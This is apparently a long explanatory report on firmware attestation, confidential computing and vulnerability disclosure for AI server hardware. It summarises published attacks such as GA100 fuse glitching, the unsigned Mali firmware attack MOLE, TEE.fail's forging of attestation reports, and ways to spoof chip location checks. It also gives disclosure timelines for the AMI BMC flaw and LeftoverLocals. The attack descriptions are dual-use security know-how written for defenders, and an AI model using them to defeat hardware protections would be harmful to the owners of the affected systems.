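Firmware is easier to check than silicon because a computer can compare it bit by bit with what the vendor released. Secure boot checks the firmware on the device itself, and attestation lets a computer elsewhere check it too. The details vary between devices, but the sequence is usually this:

1. **Root of trust.** The chip starts by running code that the manufacturer built permanently into it. The chip also holds the vendor's public key, or a hash of it, often in fuses, which are tiny one-time switches.
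2. **Signature check.** This code computes a hash of the next piece of firmware and uses the public key to check the vendor's signature. If the check fails, the chip refuses to run the firmware.
3. **Version counter.** The chip compares the firmware's version with a minimum stored in protected memory. Without this check, an attacker could install an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.
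4. **Measurement.** The chip records the hash of the firmware, called a measurement, where later code can't overwrite it. The firmware then checks and measures the next piece in the same way.
5. **Signed report.** When someone asks, the device puts its measurements in a report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip.
6. **Comparison.** A verifier, which is a program on another machine, checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from the vendor.

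Some devices combine their measurements into one running value. If H is the hash function, the rule is:

new value = H(old value followed by H(firmware))

A change to any piece of firmware, or to the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value.

All the later steps depend on step 1. If the permanent code has a flaw or an attacker can change the fuses, the later checks may all pass on malicious firmware. The version counter prevents operators from returning to an older version, even when an update causes trouble. Buyers should ask whether the vendor raises the minimum version after a serious flaw, because otherwise the counter won't block the flawed firmware.

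### One attestation exchange

Suppose an AI developer rents a server and wants to know which firmware the server's GPU is running before sending any model weights. The values in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

1. The developer's verifier picks a random number, 7f3a, and sends it to the server. This number is called a nonce, and the verifier uses it only once.
2. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU, which writes a report containing the nonce and two measurements: 91c4 for the firmware stored on the board and d02e for the firmware that came with the driver.
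3. The GPU hashes the whole report, which gives 5e77, and signs that hash with its private key.
4. The verifier receives the report, the signature and the GPU's certificates. It checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them.
5. The verifier hashes the report itself, gets 5e77 too, and uses the GPU's public key to confirm that the signature matches.
6. It checks that the nonce is 7f3a, looks up NVIDIA's reference values for those firmware versions, and finds 91c4 and d02e.

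If an attacker had altered the board's firmware, its measurement would be different, such as 3be8, and step 6 would fail. If the attacker edited the report to restore 91c4, the report's hash would change and the signature would no longer match. A report from before the tampering would contain an old nonce. NVIDIA's attestation software has separate error codes for a wrong nonce, an invalid signature and a firmware mismatch.

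A valid report proves that someone with the GPU's private key signed the measurements in it after the verifier chose the nonce. It is good evidence about the firmware only if the key is still secret and the code that took the measurements recorded them accurately.

Attestation doesn't prove that a device is secure. Genuine firmware can have serious flaws, so the verifier also needs a list of versions that the developer considers safe. The measurements describe what the device loaded, so they may not change if an attacker exploits a flaw later. A GPU's report doesn't cover the server's BMC or network cards. It also doesn't rule out hardware weaknesses such as Rowhammer, in which repeated memory access flips nearby bits.

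It can be unclear what a measurement covers. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a customer on NVIDIA's forum went through almost the same steps and then asked what the driver values represented. A match shows that the GPU loaded what NVIDIA expected, but because the firmware is mostly closed, the customer can't easily tell which code that is.

The report also doesn't prove that the GPU that produced it is the one doing the developer's work. An attacker could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and return its report. To prevent this, the software that checks the report has to set up an encrypted connection with the GPU that produced it, and the developer has to trust that software.

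### SPDM, Caliptra and NVIDIA's service in 2026

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages that devices use to prove their identity, send signed measurements and set up encryption keys. With this shared standard, server makers don't need separate software to check each brand of GPU, drive and network card. NVIDIA's driver uses SPDM to get measurements from the GPU.

The standards group DMTF announced in March 2026 that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. They adopted version 1.3.1, from July 2024. DMTF's own specification had already reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025, and DMTF (2025) reported that it had extended SPDM to cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. A buyer who asks for "SPDM support" should therefore also ask which version is supported.

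AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022 to give processors, GPUs and drives a shared, open-source root of trust. Version 2.1 adds quantum-resistant cryptography, a way to recover a device with damaged firmware, and a way for the device's owner, as well as its maker, to approve firmware (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). The whole Caliptra block has about 1.6 million logic gates, far fewer than a GPU has. Outside firms check the design mathematically, and the project publishes its tests.

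Caliptra's design is open, so a customer's experts can read it, which they can't do with the processors that check firmware in NVIDIA's H100. But this doesn't prove that a factory built the published design. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected year for the first chips with Caliptra to reach the market. A company can belong to the project without having Caliptra in its current accelerators, so the buyer has to ask about the exact chip.

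The program for an industry summit in October 2026 included two gaps, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts the project. The first is that a device's original identity comes from its maker. Engineers at Google and AMD have specified a way for data-center operators and tenants to add their own certificates, and they expect SPDM 1.5 to include it. A tenant could then check both that NVIDIA made a GPU and that it belongs to the provider's fleet. The second is that BMC firmware comes as one large signed image, so the verifier can detect a change but can't identify which program changed. Engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense proposed measuring each software package separately.

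For NVIDIA GPUs, the verifier can be NVIDIA's own cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, explain that the service takes a GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks signatures and certificates, and returns a signed result. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the nonce and a true or false value for the overall check. The developer can connect the service to a program that holds the decryption key for its model weights and releases the key only if the check passes. NVIDIA documents one such setup that uses an open-source program called Trustee.

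The service is convenient, but it makes the customer more dependent on NVIDIA, which designs the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and judges the report. An attacker who compromised NVIDIA's signing process might be able to pass every check. The service can also be a single point of failure. Intel runs a service that checks its own processors and forwards GPU reports to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns no result at all for a combined check, so a server might be unable to get its keys and start work. Operators should test how their cluster behaves when this happens.

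NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and says it deletes them when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting. Its terms for the research version forbid production use.

Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues at Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, proposed a common format for a combined processor and GPU attestation result. The proposal was still a draft, and that version expired on November 22, 2026.

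### When an attacker can change the fuses

Secure boot assumes that the permanent parts of a chip can't be changed. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GA100 chip that lets someone with physical access to a card containing it burn fuses of their choice. NVIDIA sold the chip in the A100 accelerator and also, with much of its memory and computing power switched off, in the CMP 170HX, a cheaper card for mining cryptocurrency.

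The method is voltage fault injection, briefly disturbing a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake. Kate used it to turn an 8 GB mining card into the equivalent of an A100 with 80 GB. In one calculation test the card was 18% faster than a real A100, because NVIDIA switches off some working parts of every A100 so that it can still sell chips with a few defects.

Kate also criticizes the fuse design. Nobody can practically restore a burned fuse, so burning one should only add restrictions, but on the GA100 burning some fuses removes them. NVIDIA also uses fuses for security settings, so the finding undermines an assumption behind secure boot. Kate demonstrated extra memory, speed and connections, but didn't report running unsigned firmware or stealing keys. The attack requires physical access, and there is no evidence that the H100 or later chips have the same flaw.

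For most buyers, the immediate risk is that a seller could convert mining cards and pass them off as used A100s. Kate's cards still appeared in the driver as "NVIDIA Graphics Device", so a buyer who checks each GPU's name and identity would probably notice. NVIDIA can't redesign the fuse controller in chips it has already sold. Kate told NVIDIA's product security team before publishing, and decided to publish because another researcher had independently found the same flaw.

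Attackers can also use voltage faults directly against secure boot. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a fault during the signature check can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject. A Scope 3 review under S.A.F.E. covers such attacks.

### When nobody checks the firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, contain a small controller whose firmware the operating system loads from an ordinary file. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that nothing checks the file's signature first. In an attack called MOLE, an attacker who already controls the operating system can use this gap to replace the firmware, read memory that is supposed to stay secret even from the operating system, and change an AI model's answers. MOLE copied data at more than 40 MB per second, fast enough to copy a 4 GB model in under two minutes.

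Hasan proposes that a more privileged part of the processor, which the operating system can't control, should load the firmware instead. This part would check the vendor's signature, refuse old versions, and lock the memory that holds the firmware. The lock would prevent an attacker from swapping the firmware after the check but before it runs.

These are sensible and fairly standard defenses, but there is little evidence that they work on Mali. Hasan tested FAARM in a software emulation, so the reported delay of 1.34 milliseconds is a poor guide to the delay on a phone. Hasan also extends the warning to cloud accelerators, but the same attack shouldn't work on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, which check signatures on their controllers' firmware. Buyers of less familiar accelerators should find out which files the driver loads and what checks them, and include each file in the unsigned-firmware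 test.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing combines these checks with encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with Intel's processors. The developer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and the hardware encrypts traffic to the GPU and between GPUs. Before sending its weights, the developer checks one signed report from the processor and one from the GPU. The design is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. Gu and colleagues note that this attacker may also be able to reach the GPU's settings through the BMC.

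The processor's report is the developer's evidence that the virtual machine is genuine and connected to the GPU it checked. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called van Schaik showed that they could forge this report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the attack. The researchers put a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text each time, so the researchers could match these repeats to work out the secret key that Intel's processor uses to sign its reports.

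The server was fully patched, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. With the key, the researchers could sign false reports for any machine. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU's security, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The AI software they were running had no protection.

The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap takes less than 45 minutes and also costs less than $1,000. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail team as saying that moving to DDR5 mattered because it made it possible to attack the newest Intel and AMD protections, and therefore NVIDIA's.

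Both processor makers replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel (2025) kept its earlier position and, according to Chuang and colleagues, said a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current processors. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes using attestation to prove facts about AI models, excludes both memory probing and GPU swapping from its threat model.

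The vendors published this limit in advance, but it leaves customers exposed to any operator willing to open the case. Confidential computing still helps against remote attackers, other tenants and administrators who have passwords but no access to the building.

This matters more with small providers than with large ones. At a large cloud company, a rogue employee would have to get a device past guards and cameras and into a particular server. At a small company that owns a few racks, the person who signed the contract might be able to install one over a weekend. A developer that rents from small providers should assume that a determined owner could copy its weights.

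Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors that the customer knows to be in secure buildings. Otherwise, an attacker with a key from one stolen or secondhand processor could pretend to be any server. The provider must supply a list of its processors' identities and keep it up to date, and the check doesn't help if the attacker is inside the secure building. The SL5 draft instead calls for accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets, which would have to come in future chips.

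### Backdoors, kill switches and location checks

A chip vendor might also add a backdoor on purpose. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 accelerator had one. NVIDIA designed the H20 to meet US export limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

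NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against any such features in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that criminals and hostile states can exploit a deliberate weakness, as can the government that asked for it. His main example was the Clipper chip, part of a 1990s US plan for encrypted phones in which the government would hold spare keys. Researchers found security flaws in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

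Outsiders can't determine whether NVIDIA's chips contain a backdoor, because the firmware is mostly closed and even a team with the full design files could miss a few swapped cells. The regulator therefore had reason to ask, and NVIDIA had no practical way to prove its denial. NVIDIA would lose a great deal of business if anyone found a backdoor, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

Supporters of built-in controls want two kinds of checks. Location checks, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require, would help the US catch smugglers. Usage checks would let countries or companies prove what they are doing with their chips, for example that they are keeping to an agreed limit on training. Petrie and Aarne argue for usage checks and propose adding a small processor that checks how an accelerator is being used, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering, so that a developer could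 prove compliance without showing anyone its model.

Their design answers part of Reber's objection. The checking processor would be open to inspection, its rules could change only if several agreed parties approved, and it would be required to contain no hidden means of surveillance or control. But the strictest version would permanently disable an accelerator if someone tampered with the enclosure. This is a kill switch, although it is openly declared and responds to tampering instead of a remote command. A false alarm could destroy an expensive chip, so Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms must be rare. They estimate that chips with built-in checks would replace the others in frontier AI development about four to eight years after the work starts.

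Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch that one government or company controls, because anyone who stole the key could shut down a large share of the world's AI computing at once. The argument is weaker against a location check that only responds to location queries, since that wouldn't give a thief any control over the chip. NVIDIA's attestation service already receives the IP address and identity of each GPU that a customer submits, which often gives a rough location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location software that customers could choose to install.

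The bigger difficulty is that controls may not work on an unwilling owner. TEE.fail and the GA100 finding both involved people with physical access to a chip and modest budgets. A smuggler with thousands of GPUs would have more money and a stronger motive. Someone who extracted a GPU's private key could answer location checks from another country. Built-in checks could still catch careless smugglers and make cheating more expensive, but a government shouldn't treat a valid answer as proof of a GPU's location.

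Some controls would be easier for a buyer to block than others. A buyer can block a remote shutdown command by isolating its servers from outside networks. Petrie and Aarne also describe firmware that would need occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. On an isolated network, a GPU with that firmware would stop when its permission ran out, unless the buyer had a way to bring in a new permission.

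## Reporting a flaw and coordinating the fix among vendors

Attestation doesn't reveal flaws in genuine firmware. Someone who finds one has to tell the company that can fix it, which may then have to tell many other companies before any customer gets a patch. Dated records of the 2025 AMI flaw show how long each company took.

### From private report to joint publication

The finder and the vendor usually go through eight steps:

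1. The finder sends a private report to the vendor's product security team, with the firmware version, the conditions an attacker needs, and evidence. If the flawed code comes from an upstream supplier, the finder can report it to that supplier, the server maker or both. A tenant should first check that its contract with the cloud provider allows the tests it ran.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and names a contact, and the two sides discuss a publication date. If nobody answers, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to make contact.
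3. The vendor reproduces the flaw on its own hardware. If it can't, the finder should ask which firmware version and settings it tried.
4. The vendor looks for the same flaw in its other products, and works out which other companies use the code.
5. The vendor or a coordinator assigns a CVE number, so that owners can match notices from different companies.
6. The vendor writes and tests the repair. A careful vendor also lets the finder test it.
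7. The vendor gives the repair to server makers and large cloud providers under embargo, with a date for publication.
8. Everyone publishes on that date. The finder often adds technical details then or soon afterwards.

Vendors can easily do too little at steps 4 and 6. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reviewed Supermicro's repairs for three BMC flaws that NVIDIA's offensive security team had found. One flaw let an attacker with administrator rights get around the signature check on new firmware. Binarly concluded that the original repair didn't block every variant of the attack. It also found that a similar method worked on another Supermicro device, because the company used at least three different versions of the checking code across its products. Eclypsium likewise found the AMI flaw while examining AMI's repair of a similar login bypass from 2023. Its report, *Remotely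 Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, leaves open whether that repair was incomplete or a later change caused the new flaw.

Mistakes at step 8 are less serious but can still delay a patch. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025) printed the AMI flaw's CVE number with an extra digit, so an owner who searched for the correct number could have missed the alert. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the CVE record that AMI wrote, lists the source of the discovery as "unknown" and doesn't credit Eclypsium, which found the flaw. Credit is often the finder's only reward, so leaving it out gives finders less reason to report privately.

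### What the standards ask for

Two international standards cover how vendors should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers contact with outsiders, including publishing a disclosure policy, offering a secure way to report flaws, acknowledging reports, keeping the finder informed and issuing useful advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from confirming the flaw and finding its cause to developing and releasing the repair and watching for problems afterwards. A buyer can ask a vendor whether it follows both, but neither standard sets a time limit for repairs.

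Both standards mention coordination among vendors, but FIRST, an international association of incident response and product security teams, gives more detailed guidance. In its guidelines on multi-party disclosure, FIRST advises companies to find out in advance who supplies them and whom they supply, agree on clear embargo terms, and bring in a coordinator when there are too many parties for the finder to manage. It also advises everyone to prepare for a leak, which in practice means each company should have a draft advisory and a mitigation ready well before the planned disclosure date.

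The guidance is sensible but voluntary, and a coordinator can do little about a slow company except publish without it. GIGABYTE, for example, took three months to confirm a flaw that CERT/CC had reported to it in 2026.

### Why hardware repairs take longer

AMI can't send a MegaRAC fix directly to users, as a browser maker can, because more than a dozen manufacturers build the software into their products. A manufacturer may also use it in only some of its servers. According to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), HPE uses MegaRAC in some of its Cray and Apollo machines but its own controller software in its mainstream ProLiant servers. Dell is on some lists of AMI's customers, but it confirmed that the flaw didn't affect its systems, which use Dell's own management controller.

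The server maker also has to build and sign a firmware image for each model, so an owner with a copy of AMI's patch would still have to wait for the signed image.

The server maker also has to test the patch on many boards. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four fixed versions for this flaw, depending on the BMC chip, processor type and display connector. Testing matters because a bad BMC update can leave an owner unable to control the server remotely.

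Some companies need weeks just to work out which products have the flaw. NetApp (2025), which sells storage systems, published its first notice on March 28. It cleared one product line on April 3, added a group of storage appliances the next day, and cleared four more products on April 9. On April 23 it split the appliances into two groups because half of them ran firmware without the flaw. An accurate parts list for each product would have shortened this work.

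Flaws in a GPU's own design can involve even more companies. CERT/CC expected that fixing one such flaw, LeftoverLocals, would require cooperation among hardware manufacturers, software library providers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies. If the flaw is in the silicon, the chip vendor also has to find a workaround in firmware or the driver that doesn't slow the chip too much.

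### Ninety days and longer embargoes

The best-known disclosure deadline for software is 90 days from the private report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, made it popular. Under the team's policy since 2021, if a vendor releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. The team can also allow 14 extra days for a patch that is nearly ready. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, but it adjusts this for difficult cases.

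Embargoes for processor flaws are often much longer. Researchers told chip vendors about Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws that let programs read data they shouldn't, on June 1, 2017, and published them 216 days later. The embargo for Downfall, a flaw in Intel processors, lasted almost a year, from August 2022 to August 2023. Vendors had to write microcode, and for Spectre and Meltdown, suppliers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services also had to change their software.

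A long embargo gives others time to find the same flaw. Several teams found Meltdown independently, and Google's and Anthropic's AI models both found the 2008 flaw in EDK II. Long embargoes are also more likely to break. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and worked out enough about Meltdown that the researchers published six days early. The embargo on the EDK II flaw also ended early, when AMI published the details about two months before the dates on HPE's corrected firmware.

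Waiting more than 90 days to publish a hardware flaw can be reasonable if nobody is known to be exploiting it and the vendor is making progress. The finder should ask the vendor for a dated plan and tie any extension to it. The difficulty of fixing firmware doesn't justify an extension to make up for two months in which the vendor left the report unopened.

### The AMI case in dates

Eclypsium found the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in late 2024, according to Network World. Eclypsium's account doesn't include the date it reported the flaw to AMI. The closest available date is November 28, 2024, when AMI reserved the CVE number, but this may be off by some weeks. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) covers a start-up firmware flaw from the same AMI advisory with the preceding number, CVE-2024-54084, so AMI may have reserved several numbers together.

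HPE most likely told its customers on March 11, 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) wrote on March 12 that HPE had published an advisory for the Cray XD670 the day before, and the UAE alert of March 18 already linked to HPE's bulletin. TechRadar and Network World give the date as March 20, which may be the date of a revision.

HPE seems to have had the fix even earlier. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025), a short summary of another site's article, dates the fixed firmware to January 29. That may be when HPE built the firmware, not when customers could download it. If the date is right, AMI gave HPE the fix at least 41 days before the public announcement.

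Toulas (2025) reported on April 23 that ASUS had announced fixes for four motherboards that day. The table shows days since AMI's public advisory on March 11, 2025.

| Date | Event | Days from AMI's advisory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Eclypsium finds the flaw | Unknown | Network World |
| November 28, 2024 | AMI reserves the CVE number | 103 before | MITRE |
| January 29, 2025 | Date on HPE's fixed firmware | 41 before | Cyware |
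| March 11 | AMI publishes its advisory; HPE publishes its own | 0 | MITRE, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| March 18 | Eclypsium publishes technical details | 7 | Eclypsium |
| April 17 | Lenovo appears to release its patch | 37 | Network World |
| April 23 | ASUS announces patches for four motherboards | 43 | Toulas |
| April 25 | Gigabyte lists fixed versions, with downloads to follow | 45 | Gigabyte |
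| May 15 | NetApp decides not to fix two product lines | 65 | NetApp |
| June 25 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 | NVD |
| July 16 | Deadline for US federal agencies | 127 | NVD |
| July 30 | NetApp lists a fix for its storage appliances | 141 | NetApp |

AMI took roughly 103 days, if the November date is close to the date of the report. Waiting for the server maker's release added no time for HPE's customers, 37 days for Lenovo's, and 43 days for owners of the four ASUS boards. ASUS itself may have taken less time, because its files have earlier dates, but a patch isn't much use to customers who don't know about it. Nobody has publicly measured the time from the server maker's release to installation.

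SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reported that Lenovo had already published an advisory when Eclypsium released details of the flaw, including working demonstration code. Attackers could then read how to exploit it for 30 days before Lenovo released a patch, and for 134 days before NetApp patched its storage appliances. In the meantime, NetApp advised customers to restrict access to the BMC or unplug its network cable.

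Eclypsium pointed out that the June listing was the first for any BMC flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The listing required federal agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if none were available. NetApp's fix came two weeks after the agencies' deadline.

### Which AI servers had the flaw

The clearest case is HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in three firmware versions, two of them on a physical server, and HPE fixed it in version 1.19. Gigabyte's notice covers its servers that use either of two common BMC chips, which probably includes many of its GPU servers, but it doesn't list models. Eclypsium also confirmed the flaw in an ASUS server, the RS720A-E11-RS24U, by running its firmware in an emulator. ASUS's April announcement lists only four products, all workstation boards. A buyer who saw the headline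 that ASUS had patched the flaw could easily have thought the announcement covered this server too.

The evidence that other machines are affected is weaker than press lists suggest. Network World includes Supermicro among the makers known to use MegaRAC. But Fischer, writing for a company that sells Supermicro-based servers, says in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085* that the flaw doesn't affect those servers. Supermicro's notice covers only the start-up firmware flaw.

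NVIDIA is on the same lists. In a post about BMC security, NVIDIA says that its DGX H100 relies on a BMC and that it rigorously evaluates BMC security even when components come from outside suppliers. It isn't clear from the post whether any DGX had this flaw, and Eclypsium didn't name a DGX among the devices it confirmed were affected. An owner should have asked NVIDIA to say in writing whether the flaw affected their exact model and firmware version.

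### LeftoverLocals and its unequal responses

Unlike the AMI flaw, which was in one company's code, LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from several companies. A GPU has small areas of fast *local memory*, where programs keep data they are working on. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some GPUs didn't clear this memory when a program finished, so another user's program on the same GPU could read what was left. In a test on an AMD Radeon gaming card, Trail of Bits recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user.

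Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven GPU vendors and saw the leak on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. To exploit it, an attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. The company thought large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed this, but couldn't confirm it because the providers and vendors publish so little about how their systems work.

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on September 8, 2023. CERT/CC contacted the vendors and set a preliminary publication date of December 11. In November, Trail of Bits moved the date to January 16, 2024, because vendors asked for more time. By Trail of Bits' count, the vendors had 125 days in all.

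They used the time very differently:

| Vendor | Response during the embargo | State at publication |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Replied on September 29 that its devices weren't affected | No fix needed |
| AMD | Acknowledged the report on September 14 | Still vulnerable, investigating mitigations |
| Qualcomm | Acknowledged the report on September 15 | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Apple | First replied on January 13, three days before publication | Fixes in its newest chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked |
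| Imagination | Released a fix in December 2023 | Fix available to its customers |

Testing one device can miss a flaw in a vendor's other products. Trail of Bits found no leak on the Imagination GPU it tested, but Google found it on other Imagination GPUs and told the researchers two days before publication. NVIDIA may have been safe because it had learned from academics who found similar leaks in its GPUs years earlier.

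Owners of AMD GPUs waited longest for a clear outcome. AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* states that the company began releasing mitigations in May 2024, about four months after the flaw became public. They add a mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears its registers between them. The mode can slow the GPU, so AMD leaves it off until an administrator turns it on. AMD updated the host driver for its MI300X accelerator in May 2024, but dates a firmware update for the older MI210 to June 2025. When AMD last revised the bulletin, in July 2025, it still planned to release some drivers for gaming and workstation cards in October 2025, 21 months after the flaw became public.

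AMD's safer mode makes shared GPUs less efficient, which is a real technical problem. But because the mode is optional, the decision to turn it on falls to administrators who may never have heard of the flaw. Tenants who share an AMD accelerator with strangers should ask the provider whether the mode is on.

### When to publish

Publishing the details of the AMI flaw in November 2024 would have helped attackers more than owners. Eclypsium found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs on the open internet, and says that writing an attack isn't hard for someone who knows where the flaw is. HPE's customers would have waited at least 62 days for a patch, and Lenovo's about 140. Some researchers favor publishing everything as soon as they find a flaw, because attackers may already know about it and owners can't protect themselves against something they haven't heard of. In the AMI case, owners could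 have done a great deal without a patch, mainly by taking BMCs off the internet and limiting who could reach them from inside their networks.

A warning without the technical details would have kept most of the benefit of secrecy. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, and kept the rest private. A similar notice about MegaRAC would have given operators a reason to check their BMCs before the end of 2024. It would also have drawn attackers' attention to MegaRAC, but this would have helped them little, because seven MegaRAC flaws have been made public since 2022.

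Supporters of fixed deadlines say that vendors work faster when they can't postpone publication. If AMI received the report on November 28, a 90-day deadline would have expired on February 26, 13 days before AMI published its patch. Under Project Zero's rules, the patch would have fallen just within the 14-day extension, and the technical details would have come out on March 28, ten days later than Eclypsium released them but still 20 days before Lenovo's patch. The deadline would have put pressure only on AMI, although the server makers were responsible for much of the delay.

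Vendors usually prefer to choose the disclosure date, because they know how the fix is progressing and don't want to expose customers who can't patch yet. If AMI had waited for every manufacturer, it would have stayed silent until at least July 30. Even then, two NetApp product lines would have had no fix, so AMI would have waited indefinitely. Secrecy also becomes less useful once the first manufacturer releases a patch. MegaRAC firmware isn't encrypted, so an attacker could compare HPE's old and new versions to find the change while owners of other servers didn't know they were at risk.

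Fixed deadlines fit the AMI case best, but a flaw in a shared component needs two. The upstream supplier could get 90 days to fix its code, and the server makers perhaps another 45 to release their versions before the finder publishes details that make an attack easy. On that schedule, Lenovo's patch and the four ASUS patches would have come out before the details did, and Gigabyte would have listed its fixed versions on the last day. NetApp would have missed the deadline, but its customers would have known about the flaw from the start of the 45 days. If attacks start earlier, the finder should immediately publish whatever owners need to defend themselves.

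Eclypsium's decision to publish working code after one week is hard to defend by this standard. The code made the flaw easier for less skilled attackers to exploit, although skilled ones could have written it themselves and publishing details does help defenders test their own machines. It is unclear whether publication led to the attacks that CISA confirmed 99 days later, because the catalog entry doesn't show when they began or how the attackers learned of the flaw. The server makers' patches that carry dates were out by then, so slow installation was probably a bigger problem for most victims than the timing of publication.

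### Who hears early, and whether AI developers do

Advance notice goes mainly to companies that have to change their products or systems before a flaw is made public. HPE evidently got AMI's fix early. The companies told in advance about Meltdown included the largest cloud providers and operating-system suppliers, while many smaller cloud companies learned about it from the news. In the LeftoverLocals case, CERT/CC and Trail of Bits gradually brought in Google, Microsoft and the Khronos Group, which maintains widely used standards for programming GPUs.

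Vendors may leave governments off the list of those they tell about a flaw before it is public. In January 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about Spectre and Meltdown before it told the US government. If a vendor tells a supplier in China, Chinese rules require that supplier to report the flaw to a ministry within two days.

AI developers don't normally get advance notice just because they develop AI. Google was part of the LeftoverLocals embargo, but it also makes operating systems and runs a cloud. Anthropic knew about the EDK II flaw early because its model had found it. A developer that buys its own servers may be told about a flaw early under a confidentiality agreement. A developer that rents servers depends on its cloud provider for notice, and the embargo may forbid the provider from telling tenants.

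There is a reasonable case for telling more developers. Stolen model weights can't be recalled, and a developer with a few weeks' notice could move its most valuable model to other machines or schedule a break in a training run. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and most tenants can't install BMC firmware anyway. It would also be unfair if the largest developers could protect themselves while their smaller competitors stayed exposed.

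Chip vendors should give full details early to developers that have to help with the repair, such as those that run the GPU driver on thousands of machines or need to test a mitigation that slows training. Other cloud tenants need less detail, so their provider can tell them that it will restart their servers for urgent maintenance on a certain date, without naming the component or the flaw. A developer can ask its provider to promise this notice in the contract.

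## Reading security advisories and deciding what to fix first

Once a flaw is public, each owner has to decide whether to stop work to install the patch or wait for the next planned maintenance. The danger depends on who can run programs on the machine and what is stored on it. Starting with the highest CVSS score doesn't account for these differences, because a flaw has the same score for everyone who has the product.

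### How to read an NVIDIA bulletin

NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin covered 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe was CVE-2026-24187, the Linux driver flaw discussed in the case of the Dell servers without a support license.

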